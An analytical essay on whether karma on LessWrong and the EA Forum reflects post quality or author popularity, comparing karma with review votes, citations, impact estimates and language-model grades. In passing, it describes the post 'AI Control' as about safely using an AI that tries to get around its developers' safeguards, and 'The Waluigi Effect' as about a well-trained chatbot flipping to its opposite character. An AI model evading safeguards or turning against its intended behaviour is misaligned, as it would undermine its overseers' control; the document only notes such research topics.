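# Whether karma on LessWrong and the EA Forum tracks research quality or author status and popularity

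## What karma measures and how its accuracy could be judged

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum are public discussion websites where much research on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, first appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism and serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Neither site peer-reviews posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, describes LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, as central platforms for AI safety discussion within certain communities, but excludes their posts from its analysis because they aren't peer-reviewed. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, says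 it built the Alignment Forum so that people could learn the field's core ideas from public writing instead of from conversations with a few researchers. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. In December 2025, Lightcone reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors that year as in earlier years, and that new submissions had more than tripled.

Readers cannot look at everything posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so both forums rely on votes to help them choose. The karma of a post or comment is the sum of its weighted up and down votes, and a user's karma is the total earned by everything that user has written. People disagree about what high karma on a post shows. The post may be good, but it may also have a well-known author, a conclusion its readers already agreed with, a topic with broad appeal, or a few early votes that happened to be positive.

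### From a vote to a score, and from a score to readers

A reader who approves of a post can click the up arrow to cast an ordinary vote or hold it down to cast a strong one. The number of points a vote adds, called its weight, depends on the reader's own karma. The table below shows selected rows from one that jimrandomh and other contributors maintain on LessWrong and last updated in April 2024. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gave the same numbers in June 2025, as expected, since the two sites ran on the same code until recently (*EA Forum Update*, 2026).

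| Voter's own karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

An established user with 1,000 karma adds 2 points with an ordinary vote and 6 with a strong one, while a newer user with a few dozen karma adds 1 and 2. Above 1,000 karma the weight grows slowly, and a user needs 500 times as much karma for a strong vote to go from 6 points to 16. LessWrong weights votes this way because it holds that members who have earned the community's trust should count for more than new sign-ups. *Revisiting the karma system* (2022) objects that the weighting lets a fairly small number of people decide which threads everyone else sees.

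A post's karma total alone doesn't show how many people voted or how much they disagreed. Ten points may come from ten newcomers or from one strong vote by a user with 25,000 karma. If all votes have equal weight, a post that 50 people upvoted and 30 downvoted has the same total as one that 20 upvoted and nobody downvoted.

The score now moves the post. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth* (2024), by LessWrong's developers, gives the formula that has ordered the site's front page since its relaunch:

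score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and a larger *a* makes posts sink faster. LessWrong took the method from the technology site Hacker News, where *a* was 1.8 and *b* was 2 hours, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009). With those values, used here only for illustration, a day-old post with 100 karma scores 0.28. A four-hour-old post with 10 karma scores 0.40 and ranks above it, but with only 5 karma it would score 0.20 and rank below. A handful of points in the first hours can therefore raise a post's position as much as dozens of points a day later.

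A post placed higher on the page gets more readers and therefore more votes, which keep it there for longer, so karma measures exposure as well as approval. A post's karma equals its number of readers, times the share who vote, times the average points per vote. If a post has 1,000 readers and 5 percent of them vote at an average of 2 points, it ends with 100 karma. A post with 300 readers, of whom 10 percent vote at the same average, ends with 60, even though its readers approved of it more often.

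Factors other than karma affect a post's position on the page. By default, LessWrong boosts posts about rationality and about how the world works, a change its developers made when AI posts threatened to crowd out the rest. The EA Forum moves posts about the community itself down the page, as *Follow and filter topics* describes. LessWrong later gave logged-in users a default page that drew half its posts from the old formula and half from a recommendation engine. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* reports that an early version of the engine raised the click rate on posts by 20 to 30 percent by showing those with the most sensational titles. The developers had fed the engine votes as well as clicks, but they found that voting is rare and that readers seemed to vote for such posts at least as much as for others. This is the team's impression of its own data,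 with no published figures for the votes, but it gives some reason to doubt that a vote reflects a more considered judgment than a click.

The EA Forum has gone further towards human selection. On 28 July 2026, *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) announced an experimental homepage for which moderators pick posts by hand. Tremlett estimates that they pick about six a week. The homepage also includes nearly all posts above 100 karma, with exceptions such as community posts and announcements. The karma-ordered page is still one click away, under the name "New & Upvoted". One commenter pointed out that 100 karma may be harder to reach for a post that the default page does not show.

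### What a vote means

Whether karma is accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. A vote could be a judgment of quality or a request for more of the same. LessWrong tells its members to upvote what they want to see more of. An early post on the site, *Positivist's guide to voting*, instead told readers to upvote whatever they wanted at the top of the page. The EA Forum's guidance combines several criteria. Members may upvote a post because it was useful, because others should see it, or simply because they like it, but the guidance asks them to reserve strong downvotes for serious faults, such as bad reasoning and manipulation, and not to use them to express disagreement.

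*Karma overrates some topics*, by EA Forum staff members Lizka and Ben, argued that posts on which anyone can hold an opinion collect more karma than specialist ones. A commenter, Amber, replied that this might be fine. She argued that most readers lack the expertise to judge a technical post, so their votes can't be expected to measure its quality, but a high score can still usefully show that a post is interesting and accessible. A staff member answered that they did not think karma had to reflect quality either, since its main purpose was to order the front page and signal what to read. That requires karma to track the usefulness of reading a post to some extent, but the staff member did not much mind whether a post a thousand times more useful than another got more karma at all. They also acknowledged that some people reasonably want karma to track impact, and that it gives authors feedback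 and thanks.

If votes are requests for more posts like the one being voted on, then "karma is not quality" is true but not much of a criticism. A careful post on a narrow subject that ends with 25 karma has not been misjudged, because the score reflects how few people wanted more like it. A critic would also have to show that people treat karma as a measure of quality and make mistakes as a result.

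There is some reason to think that karma is treated as a measure of quality. Lizka and Ben point out that people who want to assess the EA Forum often go straight to its list of top posts, and that authors may come to value whatever earns them karma. The forums also give heavier votes to users with high karma, which makes sense if karma reflects good judgement. If it reflects only popularity, the weighting gives popular users extra influence. (Weighting also limits the influence of throwaway accounts, which is useful whether or not karma reflects judgement.) So the forums can't rely entirely on the view that a vote is just a request for more posts of that kind.

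Amber also made a testable claim about quality, which is that high karma produces few false positives but many false negatives. On this view, posts with high karma are mostly good, while posts with low karma are a mix of poor, specialised and unread ones.

In discussions of voting on LessWrong, some members say that they vote to move a post's score towards the total they think it should have. They hold back an upvote from a post they like if its score already looks high enough, and a few will downvote a good post whose score they think is too high. This makes karma harder to interpret, because these members' votes depend on the existing score and are not independent opinions of the post.

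### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations of a high score lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Karma rises with a later, independent assessment, even among posts by one author on one topic | The link disappears once author and topic are the same |
| Author | The same text earns more under a famous name | Famous authors keep their whole lead when voters cannot see names |
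| Agreement | Of two equally good posts, the one that shares its readers' views scores higher | Good arguments against the common view score as well as good arguments for it |
| Topic | Broad subjects draw more voters, but not a larger share of upvotes | Specialist posts draw as many voters as general ones |
| Early votes | Identical posts drift apart after a lucky or unlucky start | A random first vote leaves no trace in the final score |

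Agreement is especially hard to separate from quality on posts. In 2022 both forums added a separate agreement vote for comments, which doesn't affect karma. A reader who thinks a post is well argued but wrong has still had to express both judgments with one vote.

Nothing stops several of these explanations from holding at once. A simple model puts them side by side:

log karma = quality + author standing + audience fit + early votes + noise

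Audience fit covers both agreement and topic. Noise is everything else, such as the hour of posting or a rival story that day. The logarithm is there because karma is very unevenly spread. On Reddit, a much larger discussion site with similar voting, *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point while a few had enormous scores. With raw karma, a handful of giants would decide every result. On a logarithmic scale a doubling counts the same whether it runs from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200, which also suits a process in which a better position multiplies a post's readers. (Posts at zero or below have no logarithm, so an analyst must shift the scale or drop them, and dropping them removes the very posts that voters liked least.)

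The model is a way to break down a post's karma, and its terms overlap. For example, a famous name attracts quick upvotes, so some of what looks like luck in the first hour is due to the author's standing. An analyst who compares only posts with similar early karma will miss that part of the author's advantage.

The worst leak runs between quality and author standing. Suppose that names have no influence on voters whatever, and that each extra unit of quality doubles a post's karma. Suppose too that well-known authors write posts that are one unit better on average, which is plausible, since good writing is one way of becoming well known. An analyst who has no measure of quality will find that famous authors get twice the karma of others and will credit the whole difference to fame. With an imperfect measure that captures half of the gap in quality, the famous will still seem to enjoy a premium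 of about 41 percent (the square root of two) that does not exist. In general:

apparent author effect = true author effect + the effect of whatever quality difference went unmeasured

The author effect is the extra karma a post gets because of who wrote it, with its content held equal. An estimate that leaves out quality will overstate this effect if established authors write better posts, and understate it if they rely on their reputations and post half-finished thoughts. Most people would guess that established authors write better posts, but that is an assumption.

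### Correlation and the choice of yardstick

Most of the evidence on karma consists of correlations. A correlation, *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. For example, if five posts have true quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and karma 40, 10, 80, 20 and 160, the correlation is 0.5 with karma on the logarithmic scale. The best post has the most karma, and the better post has more karma in seven of the ten possible pairs, but the worst post has twice the karma of the second best.

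The square of the correlation is the share of variance that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 means they share 0.25. Suppose someone guesses the log karma of each post, measured in doublings. If they guess the average every time, the squared errors add up to 10. If they use the best straight-line prediction from the post's quality, the squared errors add up to 7.5. Using quality removes a quarter of the squared error, and the other three quarters comes from the rest of the model. The two measures are therefore related, but one is a poor guide to the other for any single post.

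Nobody can measure a post's true quality directly, so any test of karma has to compare it with some other measure of the post's worth, and errors in that measure limit what the test can find. If a panel's ratings correlate at 0.7 with true quality, then even karma that matched quality perfectly would correlate with those ratings at only 0.7. A bias that voters and the panel share, however, makes karma look more accurate than it is.

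The forums' own later reviews are the most readily available standard for judging karma's accuracy. LessWrong holds an Annual Review, a vote on which posts from an earlier year have kept their value, and the EA Forum once held a Decade Review, a vote on the most valuable writing from the first ten years of the effective altruism movement. Reviewers have the benefit of hindsight, but they come from the same community as the original voters, can see the author's name and the old score, and are unlikely to nominate a post they never came across.

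Citations add the judgment of people outside the forums, but scholars may ignore a forum post because of its format alone. *AI Safety for Everyone* excluded all forum posts, regardless of merit. Even a post that changed how researchers work may never be cited.

Estimates of impact are meant to measure what many readers care about most, the good that a post does in the world, but they depend heavily on guesses. For instance, *Most impactful posts on Effective Altruism Forum* scores a post on an approach to AI alignment using a potential positive impact of 10 billion, a feasibility of 0.0442 and a novelty of 0.35. Giving the feasibility to three significant figures does not make it reliable, and a different guess at the potential impact could reorder the whole list.

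The remaining option is to grade the posts directly, which language models have made inexpensive. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) used one to rate about 3.16 million Reddit comments in mental health communities on seven aspects, including empathy and relevance to the topic, and compared each comment's average rating with its upvotes. It is easier to hide names and scores from graders than to remove their influence from the other measures discussed here. However, the grades reflect only what the marking scheme rewards, and a grader who cannot spot the mistake may give high marks to a fluent, well-organised argument for a false conclusion.

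## Karma compared with the forums' own later reviews

LessWrong holds its Annual Review one to two years after the posts appear, so members voted on the posts of 2024 at the end of 2025. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* describes three phases. Members first nominate posts, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Over the next four weeks members write reviews, and a post needs at least one to reach the final vote. Voters then divide a limited number of points among the finalists. The voting is quadratic, meaning that the points a vote uses rise roughly with the square of its strength, so a vote three times as strong uses about nine times as many points. The top fifty posts join a permanent collection, the Best of LessWrong. The EA Forum's Decade Review, held around the start of 2022, was simpler. Any user could give a post between -9 and +9 points, and the Forum ranked posts by those scores.

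### LessWrong's first Review

The first Review covered posts from 2018. Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible members voted, on 75 posts. Using the spreadsheet LessWrong released with the results, a reader found a correlation of 0.355 between posts' karma and their Review vote totals. Leaving out one post, which voters had marked down heavily because of its author, raised the correlation to 0.425. The correlation between karma and Review rank was -0.46, which is negative only because the best post is ranked 1.

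| Karma compared with | r | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Review votes, all posts | 0.355 | 13% |
| Review votes, without the outlier | 0.425 | 18% |
| Review rank | -0.46 | 21% |

Even at the highest of these figures, karma accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in review results. The figures are also imprecise, because 75 posts is a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.355 runs from about 0.14 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be very weak or fairly strong.

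One member who looked at the plotted data noticed that review votes rose steadily with karma up to about 150 points, but that the relation was less clear above that level. They took this as weak evidence that posts with very high karma attract further votes regardless of merit. Another member suggested that the voting system was responsible. Until 1 June 2018, LessWrong had no separate strong vote and counted every vote at the voter's full strength, which may have inflated the scores of popular posts from the first five months of that year. A third member saw a good correlation throughout, apart from three extreme posts at the top of the ranking. There are too few posts to decide between these interpretations. Some weakening would appear in any case, because a correlation is weaker within a narrow range of scores.

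### Posts that never reach the vote

The same weakening affects the whole sample. LessWrong had 1,703 new posts in 2018, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, and the 75 in the vote were about 4 percent of them. Members had picked these as worth a second look, so they probably included few forgettable posts. The correlation of 0.355 therefore shows how well karma ranks posts that somebody already thought good, which isn't a direct measure of how well it separates good posts from bad ones.

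Statisticians call this range restriction, and a worked example shows how much it can matter. Suppose that a post's review votes are a fixed multiple of its karma plus some noise. Set the total variance of review votes among the 75 posts to 1. Karma then contributes 0.355 squared, or 0.126, and noise contributes the remaining 0.874. Now suppose that karma varies twice as much among all posts as among the reviewed ones, in the sense that its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is twice as large. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, so karma's contribution rises to 0.504, while the noise stays at 0.874. The correlation across all posts would be:

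r = √(0.504 / (0.504 + 0.874)) = √0.366 ≈ 0.60

The shared variance rises from 13 to 37 percent, although karma is no better a guide to any particular post than before.

The factor of two is an assumption. A factor of 1.5 would give about 0.50, and a factor of 3 about 0.75. The calculation also assumes that karma alone decides which posts enter the Review, but members nominate posts they think are good. A post with 20 karma gets in only if somebody thinks it is much better than its score, whereas a post with 300 karma may get in because members remember it. The low-karma posts in the vote are therefore better than low-karma posts in general, which flattens the relation between karma and review votes. If this effect is large, even 0.60 could be too low. The relation may also not be linear across the full range of karma, in which case the formula's estimate could be too high or too low.

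### The Decade Review

In *Improving Karma*, Nathan Young (2022) made a similar comparison for the EA Forum, between the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 posts by inflation-adjusted karma, which corrects for the Forum having fewer voters in its early years. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, which means they shared 22 percent of their variance. Young considered this a passing grade for karma but warned that the analysis was mediocre and might contain errors.

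Young's calculation has a serious flaw. More than half of the 150 reviewed posts were outside the karma top 371, and Young gave them all a karma rank of 1,000, though their real ranks could have been anything from 372 downwards. If half of the posts are at rank 1,000 and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 371, about 97 percent of the variance in karma rank comes from the gap between the two groups. The figure of 0.47 therefore mostly reflects whether posts near the top of the Decade Review were more likely to be in the karma top 371, and their order within the 371 has almost no effect on it.

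Although more than half were missing, karma probably still did much better than chance. If the Forum had 5,000 posts at the time (a round number for illustration), a random selection of 150 would include only about 11 from the top 371, whereas Young found somewhat fewer than 75.

The comparison also leaves out high-karma posts that reviewers passed over, because Young started from the posts that did best in the Decade Review. The sample can include only the opposite kind of error, good posts with low karma. Nearly 300 of the 371 posts with the highest karma must have finished outside the Review's top 150. Some were probably too recent to take part, but the others are the cases that a critic of karma would most want to count.

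### The same people vote twice

Agreement between karma and a later review may overstate karma's accuracy, because many of the same people take part in both. A member who upvotes a post because it confirms a belief common on the forum may give it a high review vote the next year for the same reason. Suppose that quality and shared taste each contribute a variance of 1 to both scores, and that each score also has its own noise with a variance of 2. The correlation between the scores will be (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5, and half of that will come from shared taste rather than quality.

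Members with high karma have extra influence on both votes. In the Review of 2022, members with at least 1,000 karma were 36 percent of the voters and cast 56 percent of the votes. LessWrong increased this influence in the Review of 2023 by multiplying each person's votes by the weight of their strong vote, so that most long-standing members counted about eight or nine times as much as a complete newcomer. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which explains the change, calls karma "a pretty messy indicator" and gives that as a reason for not weighting the votes more steeply.

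Reputation can also carry over into Review votes. After the first Review, a member of LessWrong's team worried that the voting had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. The voting page for that Review did not show authors' names and listed the posts in random order. Raemon (2024), in a comment on *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, recalled that the team had since moved away from this design.

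Karma and review totals also both depend on how many people read a post. In the 2018 Review, about 71 percent of votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1. Voters usually leave a post at neutral if they haven't read it, and more of them will have read the high-karma posts. Because most other votes are positive, a wide readership raises a post's review total as well as its karma.

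The EA Forum had the same problem when it asked users to mark the most valuable posts of 2022 in a personal year-end summary. The summary listed posts in order of karma, and *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable (or underrated)* warns that this may have favoured posts with high scores. Lizka repeated the exercise for 2023, this time listing posts by the user's own votes and then by karma. The two leading posts had only 28 marks each. Lizka also made a list of underrated posts by dividing the number of marks by karma to the power of 1.5, so a post with twice the karma needed 2.8 times as many marks to rank equally. Both leading posts were on this list too, which suggests that the users' favourites were not simply the posts with the most karma. But the formula favours posts with many marks, and Lizka chose the power of 1.5 after trying several, because it gave the most sensible list.

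Some errors make karma look worse than it is. A vote by 59 people is a noisy measure of a post's worth. If the 2018 review votes correlated at only 0.7 with lasting value, even karma that tracked lasting value perfectly would correlate at only 0.7 with the votes, about twice the observed 0.355. Range restriction also lowers the observed correlation, while shared taste and readership raise it. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

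### Results from 2022 to 2024

The later Reviews have many more voters than the first.

| Posts from | Published | Nominated | In the final results | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 75 | 59 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 161 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

The results pages rank the posts but do not list their karma. For 2023, the ranking can be compared with LessWrong's list of that year's posts by karma. The fifty posts with the most karma had between 281 and 675 points. Of these, 26 finished in the Review's top fifty, 10 finished lower, and 14 never reached the final vote because nobody had reviewed them. By chance, about nine of the 36 finalists would have finished in the top fifty, so karma predicted the Review's ranking much better than a random draw.

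Posts further down the karma list did much worse. Of fifty posts with between 183 and 212 karma, 18 appeared in the final results and only two made the top fifty. Fewer of these posts got a review, which partly explains the difference, but even among those that did, only 2 of 18 reached the top fifty, compared with 26 of the 36 high-karma finalists.

Within the group of 36, the rank correlation between karma and Review position is about 0.34. With so few posts, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.6. The karma totals also include votes cast after the Review. LessWrong promotes the winners on its home page, which probably earns them more upvotes, so the overlap is likely somewhat larger now than when reviewers voted.

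There are large mismatches in both directions:

| Post from 2023 | Karma | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|
| *The Waluigi Effect* | 643 | No review, so not in the final vote |
| *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* | 377 | 113th |
| *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* | 339 | 146th |
| *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* | 325 | 199th |
| *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* | 205 | 21st |
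| *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* | 188 | 12th |
| *AI Control* | 281 at most | 1st |

Some of the high-karma posts that did badly were tied to an event, such as the closing of an office or a correction to a book. They were useful to readers that week, but reviewers had little reason to return to them. *AI Control*, which won, was not among the fifty highest-karma posts of its year. It is a technical post on how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to get around its developers' safeguards. The lack of a review is weaker evidence against a post than a low rank, since it may only mean that no member found the time to write one. *The Waluigi Effect*, an essay on why a chatbot trained to behave well might flip to the opposite character, had the second-highest karma of 2023 and drew 188 comments, so obscurity can't explain its lack of a review.

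The pattern for 2024 is similar. The three posts with the most karma were a fundraising appeal by Lightcone, an album of songs and a collection of OpenAI's internal emails. None received a review. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, won first place and had six posts in the review's top fifty, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Only two of Carlsmith's posts were among the fifty with the most karma, and the higher ranked 25th.

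These results partly test Amber's claim that high karma produces few false positives and many false negatives. If success means getting a written review and a positive total, 36 of the 50 highest-karma posts of 2023 succeeded, which fits the first half of the claim fairly well. If success means reaching the review's top fifty, nearly half of them failed. The second half is harder to check because a good post that few people read is also unlikely to be nominated.

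### Betting on the Review

LessWrong has also tried to forecast the Review's results. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced prediction markets, where people bet on whether each post with over 100 karma would reach the top fifty of its year. The price shows the probability bettors give that outcome, and if it rises above 50 percent, LessWrong shows the post's karma in gold.

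A program opens each market at 14 percent. Screwtape (2025), in *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents*, explains the figure. By Screwtape's count, 364 of 4,244 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma. If all fifty winners come from this group, each post in it has a chance of about 14 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a post picked at random from the whole year. Reaching 100 karma therefore raises a post's chances almost twelvefold, and about six out of seven such posts still fail. (The official total of 4,826 posts is higher than Screwtape's, which would make the gain slightly larger.)

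Screwtape thought it was easy to beat the opening price, often from the title alone, and bet against several kinds of post, including fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes, obituaries and reports on the community itself. Readers upvote an obituary to express condolence and a joke because it made them laugh, but they seldom want to reread either two years later. Screwtape was willing to bet at 99 percent odds that some of these posts would fail. The bets were still open when Screwtape wrote, so they are one experienced member's untested forecasts.

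Posts with almost the same karma can have very different market prices. Accrue, a website that lists the markets, shows a last price of 93 percent for Carlsmith's essay *On green* (337 karma) and 12 percent for *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (325 karma), a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *My Clients, The Liars* (284 karma) was at 85 percent, and *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (279 karma) was at 17 percent. Traders evidently used information that karma does not contain. Some of it may have come from the Review itself, since neither low-priced post had received a review, and late traders could have seen that these posts could no longer win. The markets were also small. Each of these four had between 12 and 39 traders.

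## Karma compared with citations, impact estimates and graded quality

Unlike the Annual Review and the Decade Review, citations would include judgments from people outside the forums. However, nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of karma with scholarly citations. *AI Safety for Everyone* leaves analysis of LessWrong and Alignment Forum content to future researchers. Researchers have already collected about 30,000 posts from the two sites for other purposes, but finding out who has cited those posts is harder.

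### Citations to forum posts

People often count citations with Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work. It reads a page's title, author and date from hidden labels in the page's code, or guesses them if there are none. In *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a member who works in search optimisation found only about 48 links from the whole EA Forum in the index. A Forum developer then offered to add the labels, so the number may have grown since. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* is a January 2023 complaint that academics still had no easy way to cite posts on those two sites.

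If a post has no recorded citations, scholars may therefore have ignored it or the index may have missed it. Another EA Forum member, who had cited Forum posts in academic articles, thought that Google was finding posts through such citations. If so, the index consists mostly of cited posts, and an analyst who relied on it would leave out most uncited ones.

Some posts later become papers, which scholars can cite. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, about how measures stop working once people aim for them, began as a LessWrong post. David Manheim, one of its authors, counted 7 citations in the first year and 50 more after that. Two newer papers he had helped develop from forum work had none yet. These three papers are only the examples Manheim offered, and they are longer than the posts that earned the karma. Manheim and colleagues spent about a hundred hours extending and reformatting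 the Goodhart post.

Authors also choose which posts to turn into papers, and they don't always succeed. The preprint archive arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's study of grokking, the sudden improvement of a neural network long after it has memorised its training examples. One of the archive's moderators apparently thought well of the content, and other researchers blamed the first rejection on the formatting. Posts that became papers were therefore selected partly for reasons unrelated to quality.

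Research on blogs gives a rough idea of what a proper count might find. *Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016), a literature review, reports correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the number of blogs that mention a paper and the number of papers that cite it. A weak correlation was to be expected because most papers had no blog mentions: bloggers had mentioned fewer than 2 percent of the papers in the Web of Science, a large citation database. Bloggers also wrote disproportionately about retracted papers. Those studies count blogs that discuss papers, whereas a test of karma would count papers that cite posts, so the figures are only weak evidence that bloggers and scholars pay attention to different things.

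### How status affects citations

Even a complete citation count would be an imperfect measure, because scholars cite for many reasons. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors of published papers how much particular references had influenced their work. Respondents rated 17,154 references from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference had motivated the entire project), and gave 54 percent of them a 1 or a 2.

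The survey also included an experiment in which a random 15 percent of surveys showed how often other papers had cited the reference and where that placed it in its field. Authors who saw these numbers rated papers in the less-cited half of their field lower on overall quality, significance, generality and novelty than authors who did not. The numbers made no substantial difference to ratings of papers in the more-cited half. All of these authors had already cited the papers they rated, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger among people seeing a paper for the first time.

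A low citation count lowers a paper's reputation regardless of its content, and a worse reputation probably leads to fewer citations later. Karma is also public. If readers treat low karma the same way, both measures include some accumulated status, which would partly explain any correlation between them.

Karma can also cause citations, because it brings a post more readers and some of them write papers. Even if quality had no effect on votes and scholars cited one in every thousand posts they read, karma would still correlate with citations, because scholars can only cite what they have come across. An analyst would have to compare posts with similar numbers of readers to rule this out.

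The survey also found that references with more citations were more likely to have had a major influence on the work citing them. The chance was 6.2 percent for references with one citation, 15.6 percent for those with 1,000 and 20.6 percent for those with 10,000. The most-cited papers are therefore even further ahead in influence than their citation counts suggest. A forum post with many citations has probably changed what some researchers do, however they first found it.

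### Estimates of impact

The only direct comparison of karma with estimated impact uses eight posts. Nuño Sempere's *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021) estimated the value of ten posts that won an EA Forum prize in 2017 and 2018. The unit was the quality-adjusted research paper (QARP), defined so that a particularly valuable paper is worth 1 QARP, a fairly valuable paper 0.1, an excellent blog post 0.01, a good blog post 0.001 and a thoughtful comment 0.0001.

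To estimate a post's value, Sempere asked what had happened because of it and divided the credit among everyone needed for that result. For example, a yearly review of AI safety charities may have influenced between $100,000 and $1 million in donations. Sempere gave its author a third of the credit and the donors and charities the rest. The table omits two of the ten projects, which Sempere valued only in dollars. For the other eight, it shows the estimated value of the post, excluding any separate value for the project the post describes.

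| Post | 80% interval (QARPs) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* | 0.04 to 0.8 | 0.42 |
| *2017 Donor Lottery Report* | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.15 |
| *Cause profile: mental health* | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* | 0 to 0.03 | 0.015 |
| *Lessons Learned from a Prospective Alternative Meat Startup Team* | 0 to 0.02 | 0.01 |
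| *EA Survey 2018 Series: Cause Selection* | 0 to 0.02 | 0.01 |
| *Why we have over-rated Cool Earth* | -0.005 to 0.02 | 0.0075 |

Sempere warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Forecasters can learn from their past predictions how often they are right when they feel nearly certain, but Sempere could check these estimates only against other people's intuitions.

In *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, Vasco Grilo (2022) compared the midpoint of each interval with the post's karma. The correlation was about 0.44 and barely changed when Grilo used the logarithm, square root or square of karma instead. For the logarithm, the p-value was about 0.27, meaning that if karma and impact were unrelated, samples of eight posts would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 27 percent of the time.

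A confidence interval shows how little eight posts can establish. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.44) / (1 − 0.44)) ≈ 0.47

standard error = 1 / √(8 − 3) ≈ 0.45

95% interval for z: −0.40 to 1.35

95% interval for r: about −0.4 to 0.9

The result is compatible both with karma being an excellent guide to impact and with high-karma posts being worse than the rest. If the true correlation were 0.44, a researcher would need about 38 posts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level.

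Grilo noted that the figure was similar to the 0.47 Nathan Young had found for the Decade Review, but the interval is so wide that the similarity means very little.

All eight posts had also won a prize, so the sample contains no ordinary posts. Their karma seems to have been similar, since Grilo's regression lines fit the midpoints in the table only if the posts averaged about 100 karma with a standard deviation of about 25. Such small differences would make any effect of karma hard to detect. The review of AI safety charities has an estimated impact so far above the others' that it accounts for 78 percent of the variance. The correlation therefore depends largely on that post's karma and on an uncertain estimate of its value.

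Sempere's estimates were not fully independent of the Forum's reaction either. Sempere cited the hiring post's many upvotes as a sign that people had found it valuable. On the post about the climate charity Cool Earth, no one had commented that they had changed their donations, and Sempere took this as weak evidence that nobody had. If such clues influenced the estimates, they raised the correlation.

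Grilo also used the results to predict how much karma each level of value should earn, and considered the predictions poor. They gave a good blog post less than half a point more than a thoughtful comment, and a particularly valuable paper 475 karma, when Grilo thought it should get closer to 10,000. Grilo attributes the predictions to the regression on the logarithm of karma, but the numbers match the regression on karma itself. The logarithmic regression would predict over 4,000 for the valuable paper. The two regressions fit the data almost equally well, yet their predictions for that paper differ by a factor of nine, so it is unsafe to extrapolate this far from eight posts near 100 karma.

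In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer objected that there is no agreed measure of impact to compare karma with. Somebody who thinks invertebrate suffering is the most important problem will find that the posts they value most have below-average karma. Grilo answered that less pressing causes ought to get less karma, because attention is limited. Sempere's scale doesn't settle this dispute, since it rates each project by the standards of its own field, without adjusting for how much the field matters. Two posts with the same rating could differ greatly in the good they do.

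### Grades from language models

A much larger comparison uses grades from language models instead of human estimates. In 2025, during a fellowship on AI and human reasoning, Matt Brooks and Alejandro Botas collected the EA Forum's posts and comments since the start of 2024. Botas had a model score every fourth post in chronological order from 1 to 10, using a marking scheme and relevant material from earlier posts.

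The marking schemes covered how valuable a post's information would be if true, how clearly and cooperatively the post was written, how sound its arguments were, how strong its evidence was and whether its level of detail suited the reader. A further score combined these into overall epistemic quality, meaning roughly how well a post helps readers form accurate beliefs. Botas left out truthfulness because it was hard to define in a way a model could apply. The models also estimated how famous the author was, how controversial the post was, how likely its ideas were to spread and how clickable its title was.

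Botas first tried grading each post's overall epistemic quality with a very short prompt. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, grades from more capable models correlated more strongly with karma. The longer marking schemes raised the correlation again, even when the same model did the grading. Botas concluded that the grades tracked real quality to some extent.

Botas found that better graders agree with karma more. This should happen if karma and the grades both contain information about quality, but a more capable model should also be better at recognising what EA Forum readers like. In *I've solved content discovery*, the blogger philosophybear compared a model's judgments with readers' ratings in an essay contest run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and found that the model predicted the readers' preferences extremely well. Readers voted for essays they liked, so the result shows that models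 can predict taste, but not whether they recognise quality.

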